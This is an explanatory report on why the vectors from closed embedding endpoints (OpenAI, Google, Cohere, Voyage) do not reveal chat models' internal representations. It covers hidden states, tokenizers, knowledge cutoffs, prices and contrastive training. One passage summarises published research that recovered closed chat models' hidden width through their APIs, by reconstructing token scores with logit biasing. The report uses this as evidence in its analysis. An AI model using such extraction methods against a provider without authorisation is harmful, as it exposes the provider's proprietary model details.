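# Why closed-model embedding endpoints do not reveal the internal representations of chat models

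## What does an embedding endpoint return, and what is inside a chat model?

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text so that a computer can compare it with other pieces. Several companies that sell access to chat models, the generative language models behind products such as ChatGPT, also sell access to an embedding endpoint, a service that takes a text and returns one vector of fixed length. Programmers use these vectors for search, clustering and recommendation. Some researchers use them to study chat models, because the providers keep the chat models' weights and internal states closed but let anyone with an account query the endpoint. These researchers measure the arrangement of a set of concepts in the endpoint's vectors and attribute it to the chat model.

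That inference holds only if the vectors come from inside the chat model, or from something that closely resembles its internal representations. To judge whether it holds, we need to know what a chat model computes when it processes a sentence and which part of such a computation an endpoint returns.

### One sentence through a chat model

Almost all chat models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks). For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave one of Anthropic's chat models the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". If we assume for simplicity that the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, makes each word one token, the model receives eight tokens.

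*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The model first looks up each of the eight tokens in a table that has one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. These rows are the token embeddings. Context does not affect this first step, so both occurrences of "the" get the same row, and "capital" gets the row it would get in a sentence about capital gains.

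The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer, and at every position in the sentence, the model adds two updates to the vector it already holds there:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward update transforms what is already at that position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. In the usual design for text generation, attention can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so the hidden states at "capital" receive no information from "Dallas", which comes five words later. Only the last position, "is", has access to the whole fragment.

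After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by a second table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token (ideally "Austin"), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The customer of a closed chat model gets the resulting text but not the hidden states, which stay on the provider's machines.

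### The same sentence through an endpoint

An embedding endpoint returns much less data than a chat model computes internally. The sample request in OpenAI's technical reference, *Create embeddings*, contains a text and the name of an encoder, the model behind the endpoint. The response contains one vector, the encoder's name and a token count. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, gives the vector's default length as 1,536 numbers for text-embedding-3-small and 3,072 for text-embedding-3-large. Both encoders date from January 2024, and OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still lists them as the company's newest.

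The vector has the same length whether the input is a single word or 8,192 tokens, the most the service accepts. Customers can request a shorter vector, but they cannot choose a layer or a position, so they cannot get the internal state at "Dallas" in the example sentence. A researcher who wants a vector for "Dallas" has to send the word alone.

Encoders have hidden states too. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) describes a family of encoders built at OpenAI. The software adds an end marker to the text and uses the last layer's hidden state at that marker as the embedding. Training on pairs of related texts makes this state a summary of the whole input. The returned vector is therefore a hidden state of the encoder, not of a chat model.

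The literature uses the word "embedding" for three different things without distinguishing them. Ferrando and colleagues use it for the rows of the input table. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for hidden states from any depth of a model. OpenAI uses it for the vector that its paid endpoint returns. This report calls the table rows token embeddings, what the layers compute from them hidden states, and the vectors that the endpoint returns endpoint vectors. A token embedding is the same in every sentence, a hidden state changes with the words before it, and an endpoint vector represents a whole text.

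### How much a chat model holds

Outsiders cannot count a closed model's hidden states, but they can count an open model's to get a sense of scale. Gaperon, the open model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers each. Counting the token embeddings as layer 0, a 20-token prompt produces 33 × 20 = 660 vectors, or 660 × 4,096 = 2,703,360 numbers. That is 880 times as many numbers as in OpenAI's larger endpoint vector and 1,760 times as many as in the smaller one. A 200-token answer would add about 27 million more.

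These ratios are a poor measure of the quantity of information, because the model computes all 660 vectors from the same 20 tokens and neighbouring layers overlap heavily. But someone who wants to study "the" representation of the prompt has 660 candidates, and the model's design does not mark any one of them as the right choice.

Neelakantan and colleagues write in their introduction that in generative models, information about the input is typically distributed over multiple hidden states, and that most transformers that produce text token by token do not learn a single representation of it. They cite other work for this and did not test it themselves, but it was their reason for building an encoder. According to a summary of a talk by Neelakantan, published by the data company Scale, the team set out to make a model explicitly optimised to produce one vector for an input because GPT-3,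 the generative model OpenAI already offered, was not.

Later work on open models is consistent with the remark. Skean and colleagues used the output of each layer of several language models as a text embedding and scored it on 32 standard tasks, such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one, with average gains between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The final layer is specialised for predicting the next token.

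Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, explain why predicting the next word can work against summarizing a text. They compare a sentence in which a chief executive says a deal was "done" with one in which a surgeon says a procedure was "done". They argue that just before the last word, the model has to prepare much the same prediction in both cases, so the two final states may lie close together despite the different subjects. They also tested whether averaged vectors could match the first part of a long document to its own continuation. Averaged hidden states were competitive only in the earliest layers. In the deeper layers, averages of the value vectors, which are intermediate results inside the attention step, did better. The model therefore did hold information about the passage as a whole, but the hidden states, which are usually used to extract it, were not the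 best source.

Researchers with access to the weights therefore have to choose which layer and token position to read representations from. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives two common choices of position, the last token or an average over the tokens of the response. The researchers' findings apply to the model, layer and position they report, whereas an endpoint vector does not correspond to any stated layer or position of a chat model.

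### Cosine similarity and concept geometry

Whatever vectors a researcher settles on, the usual measure of how related two of them are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its endpoint vectors to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the result is just the sum of products.

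Three numbers are enough to show how to compare embeddings. OpenAI's technical reference gives a shortened sample vector, (0.267, 0.535, 0.802), which is evidently a placeholder because its entries are 1, 2 and 3 divided by the square root of 14. If it represents "cat", we can invent two more vectors of length 1, (0.485, 0.485, 0.728) for "dog" and (0.802, 0.535, 0.267) for "lorry". The cosine similarity of cat and dog is 0.13 + 0.26 + 0.58 = 0.97, compared with 0.71 for cat and lorry and 0.84 for dog and lorry. Straight-line distance gives the same ranking, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(a, b). The distances for the three pairs, in the same order, are 0.24, 0.76 and 0.56.

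Concept geometry is the pattern found by comparing many concept vectors in this way: the distances between them, the directions from one to another, and the clusters they form. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022), which announced the company's endpoint, illustrated the idea with an example in which the vector for "canine companions say" is closer to the vector for "woof" than to the one for "meow".

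A geometry belongs to a particular set of vectors. With Gaperon, a researcher could place cat, dog and lorry in one prompt, read their three states at each layer and obtain 33 geometries, one per layer. Placing the same words in a different prompt would change every geometry except the one at layer 0, where the model has only looked up each token's vector in the embedding table. A complete description of a chat model's concept geometry therefore specifies which states were used, from which layer, and in response to which texts.

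### What counts as an internal representation

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computation, and it uses the word "representation" more or less strictly. Ferrando and colleagues use it as a synonym for "activations", which makes any hidden state a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word, and distinguishes three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that a later stage could use. At the third, a later stage does use it. The paper finds the first level fairly common in machine learning and does not call it a mistake, since each level suits different research.

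At the first level, an endpoint vector represents the text that the customer sent. But a claim that a chat model "represents" two concepts as close together is usually meant to explain the model's answers, so the third level is the relevant one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a property can be decodable from a state without playing any part in the model's behaviour. They cite experiments in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Researchers commonly test for this by removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. In this stricter sense, an internal representation is a state that the model itself computes and that affects its output.

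The Dallas sentence shows what meeting that standard involves. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and have access to its models' weights, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence with "Austin". They found a group of internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept) for Texas, between those for Dallas and those for the answer. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the features for California, which they had located with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore contributed to the original answer, although a more direct path from the prompt to the answer also contributed. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

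No customer can run this experiment with an endpoint vector. If someone changes every number in the vector for "Texas", the chat model will still answer "Austin", unless it uses that vector to compute its answer. Endpoint vectors do influence chat answers in one indirect way, through retrieval, where a program compares vectors to find documents relevant to a question and pastes their text into the prompt. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) mentions knowledge retrieval in ChatGPT as one application. The vectors only select the documents, which the chat model then processes as ordinary tokens.

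### Why people confuse the two

It is easy to mistake the vectors from an embedding endpoint for a chat model's internal representations. Programmers reach both services with the same account and software library, and in OpenAI's Python examples, embedding and chat requests differ by little more than the function name. The first encoders on OpenAI's endpoint also shared the names of the GPT-3 models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci. OpenAI introduced them as "descendants of GPT-3", which suggests a connection but leaves unclear how much of GPT-3 they retained. The December 2022 encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, kept the name ada.

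In January 2024, OpenAI announced its two current embedding models in the same post as updates to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were its chat models at the time. The post defines an embedding as a sequence of numbers that represents "the concepts within content". That definition is adequate for a developer building a search tool, but a researcher who wants to know how GPT-4 organises concepts can easily take it to mean that the embeddings will show this.

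## What shows that the endpoint runs a different model from the chat model?

A company could supply an embedding endpoint by running its chat model on the customer's text and returning one of the hidden states. It could also copy the chat model's weights, or those of an older model from which the chat model descends, and train the copy further as an encoder. Or it could train an encoder that shares nothing with the chat model. The returned vector comes from inside the chat model only in the first case. In the second, how closely the encoder resembles the chat model depends on what the further training changed.

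Part of the answer is in the providers' own documents. Here, a fact about an endpoint is "documented" if the provider has stated it, "inferred" if it follows with reasonable confidence from the provider's other statements, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Anthropic, Google and Cohere

Anthropic is the simplest case because it has no embedding endpoint. It writes in *Embeddings*, a page of its developer documentation, that it "does not offer its own embedding model", and it refers customers to Voyage AI, an embedding company owned by the database firm MongoDB. Customers get an access key from MongoDB and send their text to MongoDB's servers, so Anthropic's chat model, Claude, never processes it. Researchers who follow Anthropic's recommendation would be wrong to attribute the results to Claude, because the embeddings come from another company's model.

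Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings* gives vector lengths and input limits but not the weights the encoders started from. Two details on that page show how little such a product reveals about a chat model. If the customer labels a text as a search query, the service adds "Represent the query for retrieving supporting documents:" to the front before encoding it. Texts labelled as documents get a different phrase, so the same text can have two vectors. Voyage also says that all the models in its fourth series, which come in several sizes, produce compatible vectors, so a customer can encode documents with the large model and queries with a small one. Separately trained networks do not normally produce directly comparable vectors, so Voyage presumably trained these models to arrange their vectors in the same way.

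Google has disclosed more about its encoder's origin. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini Embedding* that they started from the weights of Gemini, the language model behind Google's chat products, and trained them further to make an encoder. Unlike a chat model's attention, the encoder's attention runs in both directions, so in the sentence about Dallas the later word "Dallas" can alter the state at "capital". The encoder then averages the last layer's states and passes the average through an additional layer that Gemini doesn't have, which the team initialized with random weights.

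Google built its embedding model from a Gemini model, but Lee and colleagues' description of the architecture does not specify which version or size, or whether that model had already been trained as a chat assistant. Anyone crediting a finding to "Gemini" would still have to identify the specific model.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, presents Embed v4 as a search model. The model accepts text and images in a single input of up to 128,000 tokens and returns one vector. Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* describes the Embed family as "enterprise-focused large language models." Chat models are usually called large language models too, but here the term describes the type of network and doesn't mean that Embed is a chat model.

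The table grades what each provider has disclosed.

| Provider and encoder | Vector length | Is it separate from the chat models? | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: none | none | Documented: no endpoint exists | none |
| Voyage AI: Voyage 4 series | 1,024 by default, 256 to 2,048 on request | Documented: another company's models | Unknown |
| Google: Gemini Embedding (2025) | 3,072, or 768 or 1,536 | Documented | Documented: Gemini, version not given |
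| Cohere: Embed v4 | 256 to 1,536 | Inferred from its separate name and purpose | Unknown |
| OpenAI: first encoders (2022) | 1,024 to 12,288 | Documented | Documented: GPT-3 |
| OpenAI: text-embedding-3 (2024) | 1,536 and 3,072 by default | Inferred | Unknown |

OpenAI's current encoders need the most work, since the company has not explained their origin and has left only indirect evidence.

### OpenAI's release dates

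OpenAI has not replaced the embedding models it released in January 2024. In late 2026, its catalogue page for the larger one, *text-embedding-3-large*, still describes it as the company's "most capable embedding model" and lists only one version. Between those dates, OpenAI released more than fifty text-generating models, counting variants, and no new text embedding model, according to *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained tracker on endoflife.date.

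The next table lists the encoders and some of the chat models together in order. The tokenizer entries come from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, except GPT-5's, which comes from Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, the documentation of an independent software library. The status column is current as of late November 2026.

| Model | Released | Tokenizer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | December 2022 | cl100k_base | Active |
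| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | cl100k_base | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | cl100k_base | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | cl100k_base | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| text-embedding-3-small and -large | January 2024 | cl100k_base | Active |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | o200k_base | Shutdown due January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | o200k_base | Shutdown due December 11, 2026 |
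| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not given | Active |

The volunteers' tracker is not fully reliable. It dates text-embedding-ada-002 to January 2022, whereas OpenAI gives December 2022. But its October shutdown dates match an OpenAI email that a customer copied into *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on the company's developer forum.

The dates nearly rule out GPT-4o and every later chat model. OpenAI finished the encoder by January 2024, so it cannot be a chat model trained later, or a descendant of one, unless OpenAI quietly put a new model behind the old name. That would have caused serious trouble for customers who store millions of vectors in databases and compare new ones with them, because the old and new vectors would no longer be comparable. In the forum thread, which includes a correction that text-embedding-3-small is not being retired after all, one participant raises the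 same concern and argues that embedding models should get a full year's notice.

The shutdowns show only that OpenAI manages its chat and embedding models on separate schedules. Customers can no longer send requests to GPT-4, while the embedding endpoint still works and none of the embedding models is on OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. But OpenAI could keep GPT-4 running behind the endpoint if it had a reason to. It tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it evidently keeps some retired weights in working order.

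### What the tokenizer rules out

The tokenizer is a useful clue to whether two models share an origin, because it assigns each token the number of its row in the model's table of token embeddings. OpenAI's tokenizer guide gives the numbers for "antidisestablishmentarianism". Both cl100k_base and o200k_base split the word into six tokens, but cl100k_base has "establish" and "ment" where o200k_base has "est" and "ablishment". Even the pieces they share have different numbers. For example, the opening "ant" is token 519 in cl100k_base and token 493 in o200k_base.

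An encoder that started from a chat model's weights will normally have kept that model's tokenizer, because each row of the model's embedding table corresponds to one of the tokenizer's tokens. In cl100k_base, for example, "ant" is token 519. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, so if it were fed text split by cl100k_base, it would look up row 519 for "ant" and get the embedding of an unrelated fragment. A developer could replace the embedding table and retrain the model, but would gain little by doing so. All of OpenAI's encoders since December 2022 use cl100k_base. The tokenizer and the dates both make it unlikely that these encoders are related to GPT-4o or GPT-5. The tokenizer table in OpenAI's guide stops at the GPT-4o generation, so it does not show which tokenizer GPT-6 Astra uses.

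Despite its name, text-embedding-ada-002 is probably not the original GPT-3 ada with some extra training, because it uses a different tokenizer. GPT-3 models use the older r50k_base, which splits "2 + 2 = 4" into five tokens, while text-embedding-ada-002 uses cl100k_base, which splits it into seven.

A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models are related than different tokenizers are that they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo all use cl100k_base, as the encoders do. But a tokenizer is separate from the model's weights, and OpenAI's is open source, so OpenAI or anyone else could have used it for an encoder trained from random weights.

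### What the encoder knows

OpenAI states in its embedding guide that the text-embedding-3 models lack knowledge of events after September 2021. OpenAI's *Models* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, more than four and a half years later. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a cutoff of May 18, 2026 for the most capable chat model in a line-up newer than GPT-6 Astra's.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the encoders' training cutoff. An encoder with no information about the product can place the word "ChatGPT" only by its fragments and the surrounding text, while a current chat model was trained on many documents that contain the name. An odd position for "ChatGPT" among the endpoint's vectors for technology companies and products would therefore not show how GPT-6 Astra represents the term. OpenAI describes the old cutoff as less of a limitation for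 embeddings than for text generation. That is fair for search, which relies heavily on the words in the documents, but the cutoff matters more to someone studying what a model has learned about the world.

The encoders' knowledge cutoff also narrows down their possible ancestors. Further training can give a model later knowledge, but it does not normally erase everything the model learned about a two-year period, so an encoder should know about events at least up to its ancestor's cutoff. In the post that announced the encoders, OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo's "updated knowledge cutoff" as one reason GPT-4 customers were switching to it. That cutoff is later than the encoders', so they probably do not descend from GPT-4 Turbo, even though they share its tokenizer.

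The original GPT-4 has the same training cutoff as the endpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the point where the vast majority of that model's pre-training data ends, and the company gave the same month for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This match does not show that the endpoint is connected to a chat model, though it is the strongest evidence for a connection in the documents. Companies use the same large collection of text to train many models, so two networks with unrelated starting weights can have the same cutoff.

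### Input limits and prices

Input limits are weak evidence about whether the endpoint and the chat model run the same network. GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, more than 100 times the encoders' limit of 8,192. However, a provider can set a limit below what the network could handle, to save computing costs or because it trained the encoder only on shorter texts. The standard version of the original GPT-4 had the same limit as the encoders, but this may be a coincidence, since 8,192 is a power of two and engineers often choose such numbers. The encoders also accept no images, unlike all of OpenAI's latest chat models, but a company could leave that feature out of an endpoint.

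Prices from the same date provide a little more evidence. An embedding model processes a text once, as a chat model does with a prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. If the endpoint ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, embedding a text would therefore cost OpenAI about as much as reading a prompt of the same length. In January 2024, OpenAI charged $0.50 per million input tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheapest chat model in that month's announcement. It charged $0.13 for text-embedding-3-large, almost four times less, and $0.02 for text-embedding-3-small, 25 times less.

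The obvious explanation for the price gap is that the small encoder is a much smaller network. If so, it is not GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not start from a full copy of that model's weights. This is an inference, because companies do not set prices by cost alone, and the gap for the large encoder is narrow enough that a discount could account for it. Comparing prices across years would be misleading, since GPT-6 Luna, a small chat model from September 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, less than text-embedding-3-large.

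### The vectors that customers can shorten

The best documentary evidence that the endpoint does more than read out a chat model's state is that customers can cut numbers off the end of a vector and still have a useful embedding. OpenAI advertises this as a convenient way to save storage. On MTEB, a standard collection of tests for text embeddings, OpenAI reports that the first 256 of the 3,072 numbers in a text-embedding-3-large vector outperform all 1,536 numbers in a vector from the previous encoder, text-embedding-ada-002.

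Training a chat model would not put the most useful information at the front of its hidden states, because the order of the numbers makes no difference to the layers that use them. OpenAI confirms that this ordering in the embeddings is deliberate. It says it trained both encoders with a technique that lets developers trade performance against cost. So the company trained at least part of the system behind the endpoint for a purpose unrelated to chat.

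OpenAI could have left a chat model's layers unchanged, added one layer on top, and trained only that layer to put the useful information in the vector's first dimensions. The vectors would then be a transformed version of the chat model's states. No statement by OpenAI rules this out, but it would be an unusual way to build a commercial encoder, because training the whole network generally gives better results. The price of text-embedding-3-small also makes this less likely.

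### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI disclosed more about its first encoders. Neelakantan and colleagues described in 2022 how they built them. Lee and colleagues summarise the method as starting from GPT-3 and continuing with contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors. The largest encoder had 175 billion parameters, the same number as the largest GPT-3.

The company appears never to have published a comparable account of text-embedding-ada-002 or the text-embedding-3 models. The January 2024 launch post gives their vector lengths, prices and scores on two benchmarks, and links to a paper on the technique for shortening the vectors. Neither the post nor the developer guide nor the catalogue page gives the architecture, the number of parameters or the starting weights.

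One small hint of continuity is that the launch post lists Arvind Neelakantan, first author on the 2022 paper, among some forty contributors, though the acknowledgements cover the chat models and other products in the post as well as the encoders. OpenAI may well have used the same method again, starting from a newer generative model, perhaps a small one from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That would fit the tokenizer, the cutoff and the prices, but so would an encoder that OpenAI trained from scratch on its own text collection. It is unknown whether the encoders share an ancestor with GPT-4.

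### Can the length of the vectors settle it?

In 2024, two groups of researchers found a way to measure the width of closed chat models from outside. Width is the number of entries in each hidden state. If the embedding endpoint returned a chat model's hidden state unchanged, the length of the embedding vector would equal the chat model's width, so it seems natural to compare the two.

The method relies on the last step of text generation, where multiplication by a table turns the final hidden state into token scores:

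z = W h

Here h is the hidden state with d entries, W is the table, and z is the list of scores. With cl100k_base, z has about 100,000 entries, but d is only in the thousands. Every z is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. If d were 2, for example, every list of scores would be a combination of any two independent lists. The researchers could therefore find d, the model's width, by sending many prompts, collecting more than d lists of scores, and counting how many were independent. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but customers could also raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which gave the researchers enough information to reconstruct the full lists.

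Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured a width of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, a small generative model from 2023. They also measured GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld its width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

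Neither of the current encoders returns 4,096 numbers, so if the estimate is right, the endpoint does not return an unaltered hidden state of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The encoder could still be connected with that model, because a single added layer can change the length. Gemini Embedding has such a layer, a linear projection that multiplies the averaged hidden state by a matrix and always produces 3,072 numbers, whatever Gemini's width is. A matrix with 3,072 rows and 4,096 columns would do the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It would have about 12.6 million entries, very few compared with the billions of weights in a large language model. Customers can also choose a shorter output, which makes the comparison of lengths even weaker evidence.

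A matching vector length would not prove much either. Google's encoder and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large both return 3,072 numbers by default. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers, which is also the length of the longest vector that Cohere offers, so its match with the width of babbage-002 may not mean that the two are related. Such coincidences are common because developers choose from a short list of convenient sizes.

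A match between vector length and model width has a documented explanation only for the first encoders. OpenAI's original ada and babbage encoders returned 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, the same as the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured for the generative models of those names. The encoders started from GPT-3 models and returned a hidden state directly, so their vectors kept those models' widths. However, the equal lengths show only that the networks had the same shape, because training changes the values of the weights but not their number. Neither group published a width for GPT-4, whose tokenizer, cutoff and original input limit all match those of text-embedding-3-large.

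## How is a language model turned into an embedding model?

A language model computes hundreds of hidden states for a short text, and its training does not directly reward placing related texts close together. To turn it into an embedding model, a company must choose a rule for reducing those states to one vector, then train the network until the vectors work well for search. Neelakantan and colleagues published OpenAI's detailed recipe in 2022 under the name cpt-text, and Lee and colleagues published Google's in 2025. The OpenAI recipe is old, but most of its steps are still standard.

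### The starting weights

OpenAI made cpt-text in four sizes, all starting from GPT models.

| Size | Parameters | Vector length | Pairs of texts per training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 300 million | 1,024 | 12,288 |
| M | 1.2 billion | 2,048 | 6,912 |
| L | 6 billion | 4,096 | 5,896 |
| XL | 175 billion | 12,288 | 4,976 |

Neelakantan and colleagues report that contrastive training alone did not produce useful representations, so they started from pretrained models. A likely reason is that each contrastive example provides little information. Next-token prediction has a target at every position, so a 500-token passage provides about 500 corrections. A contrastive example indicates only that two whole passages belong together.

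This finding makes it less likely that OpenAI trained text-embedding-3 from random weights. But if it started from a pretrained model, that model need not have been a chat model, or even one that writes text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) lists several dozen open encoders with their backbones, the pretrained models whose weights they started from. Many of the smaller encoders started from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation.

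Google again started from Gemini when it built a newer encoder that also accepts images, audio and video. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) describes starting from Gemini's weights as the encoder's "pre-training" stage, and everything specific to embeddings comes after that.

### From many states to one vector

Engineers call the rule that reduces many hidden states to one vector pooling. Most pooling rules are weighted sums of the last layer's states h₁ to hₙ, one for each of the text's n tokens:

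x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Last-token pooling sets αₙ to 1 and the other weights to 0. Mean pooling sets every weight to 1/n. The choice affects the result even when the states are the same. For example, if a three-token text has the states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), last-token pooling returns (0, 1), while mean pooling returns (0.60, 0.53). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.66.

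OpenAI used last-token pooling for cpt-text, taking the state at the end marker as the text's vector. The software also put a marker at the start of each text. During training, OpenAI used square brackets as the markers for one text in each pair and curly brackets for the other, because this made training more stable. So even in 2022, a text's vector depended partly on which role the text played.

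Last-token pooling suits a model in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In the eight-token sentence about Dallas, this gives 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 connections. Google's encoder uses two-way attention, which allows all 64, so it applies the weights it inherited from Gemini to 28 connections that ordinary text generation never uses.

Every position then has access to the whole sentence, so it makes sense to average the states. The matrix that turns the average into 3,072 numbers starts out random, so no single number in the vector corresponds to a particular number in Gemini's states. On its own, a random projection to that many dimensions would roughly preserve the distances between Gemini's averaged states, but training then changes the matrix together with the rest of the network.

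Two encoders with the same backbone can differ in all these respects. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists eleven encoders built on Mistral models. To pool the hidden states, some take the last token's, some average all the tokens', and two add a trained attention layer. Someone who knows only that an encoder was built on a Mistral model cannot tell how its vectors relate to that model's hidden states.

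### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training needs pairs of related texts. OpenAI used neighbouring pieces of text from the internet. Google started with titles and the passages below them, taken from a billion-scale web collection. Nobody has to label these pairs, because texts that appear close together on a page are assumed to be related.

At each step, the encoder turns a whole batch of pairs into vectors. For the first text of each pair, the second text of the same pair counts as the right partner and the second texts of all the other pairs count as wrong ones. In the largest cpt-text batches, every text had one right partner and 12,287 wrong ones. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

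L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the text and its right partner, and each sᵢ⁻ is the cosine similarity between the text and a wrong partner. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction works like the probability of choosing the right partner, and the loss falls towards 0 as that probability approaches 1.

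Take the query "capital of Texas". The matching passage is about Austin's role as the state capital, and the batch also contains a passage about the economy of Dallas and a bread recipe. Suppose the three similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing each similarity by the temperature and exponentiating gives e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e¹ ≈ 2.7. The matching passage's share of the total is 2,981 / 3,387 ≈ 0.880, and the loss is −ln 0.880 ≈ 0.128.

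Lowering the similarity of the Dallas passage from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces its exponential to about 20 and the loss from 0.128 to 0.008. Lowering the similarity of the recipe by the same amount, from 0.1 to −0.2, reduces the loss only to 0.127. Training pushes each wrong partner away with a strength proportional to its exponential. At the original similarities, the push on the Dallas passage is therefore e⁵, or about 148, times as strong as the push on the recipe. At a temperature of 1, it would be only about 1.6 times as strong.

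Contrastive training therefore most strongly affects texts that are already close to each other. This helps search engines, since someone who asks for the capital of Texas does not want an article about business in Dallas. But it also changes the distances that a researcher would interpret as relations between concepts. The same network encodes queries and passages, so pulling the query towards a passage about Austin and away from one about Dallas tends to separate the two passages as well. The distance between them then reflects both how closely the cities are related and which questions each passage answers.

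The loss also depends only on the differences between the similarities. Adding 0.1 to all three similarities in the example multiplies every exponential by e, which cancels out, so the loss stays at 0.128. A similarity of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning across encoders.

OpenAI applied the loss in both directions, so that the model also had to match each second text to its first, and made the temperature a learned parameter. Large batches were essential. Increasing the batch for the smallest model from 1,536 pairs to 12,288 raised its score on a question-answering search test from 71.4 to 84.7. Neelakantan and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that larger batches are more likely to contain a wrong match that is hard to tell from the right one.

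### Choosing the wrong answers

To handle those difficult cases, Google adds a second stage of training on sets of three texts: a query, a right answer and a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the right answer but does not answer the query. To find hard negatives, Lee and colleagues first trained a preliminary encoder without any and collected the passages it placed closest to each query. Gemini then scored how well each passage fitted the query, and the lowest-scoring passages made the best hard negatives. Training on them corrects the encoder where it places a passage close to a query but Gemini scores the match as poor.

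Gemini also wrote artificial search queries and product reviews for the training data and filtered out bad examples. Adding the artificial classification data raised the average score on four classification tests from 57.57 to 75.17. Gemini therefore influences the encoder through both its weights and the training data it wrote and filtered. If Google had trained an unrelated network on the same data, the vectors would still have reflected some of Gemini's judgements about which texts belong together.

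A batch can also contain a "wrong" partner that is a good match. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes these false negatives as noise that can hinder training. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by not counting a repeat of the right answer as a wrong one. This matters in classification, where many examples share a label. They also avoid pushing queries away from one another, because some of them would be related. These choices improve search and classification, and they also help determine which texts the model places close together.

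### What each objective rewards

A chat model's original training uses a loss of the same general form, −log p, but here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. To continue "What is the capital of Texas?", it helps the model to encode that the text is a question, that it is in English, and that the sentence has just ended. In a longer text, it also helps to track tense, tone, list layout, or whether a quotation is still open, since any of these can affect the next token.

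An encoder gains little from most of that. A question and the passage that answers it need similar vectors, so training rewards the encoder for ignoring differences in form, length and style and keeping what the two texts share, which is mostly their subject. Even for search, it can be hard to decide what to keep. Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that a sentence and its negation might both be relevant to a query without being similar in meaning. They offer this as a possible reason why longer training improved search while scores on sentence-similarity tests fell.

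The two tasks also require very different amounts of information. Choosing one passage out of 12,288 takes about 13.6 bits. The vector has to hold more than that because the competing passages change with every batch, but only details that help tell passages apart reduce the loss. In next-token prediction, any detail that improves the prediction at any position reduces the loss.

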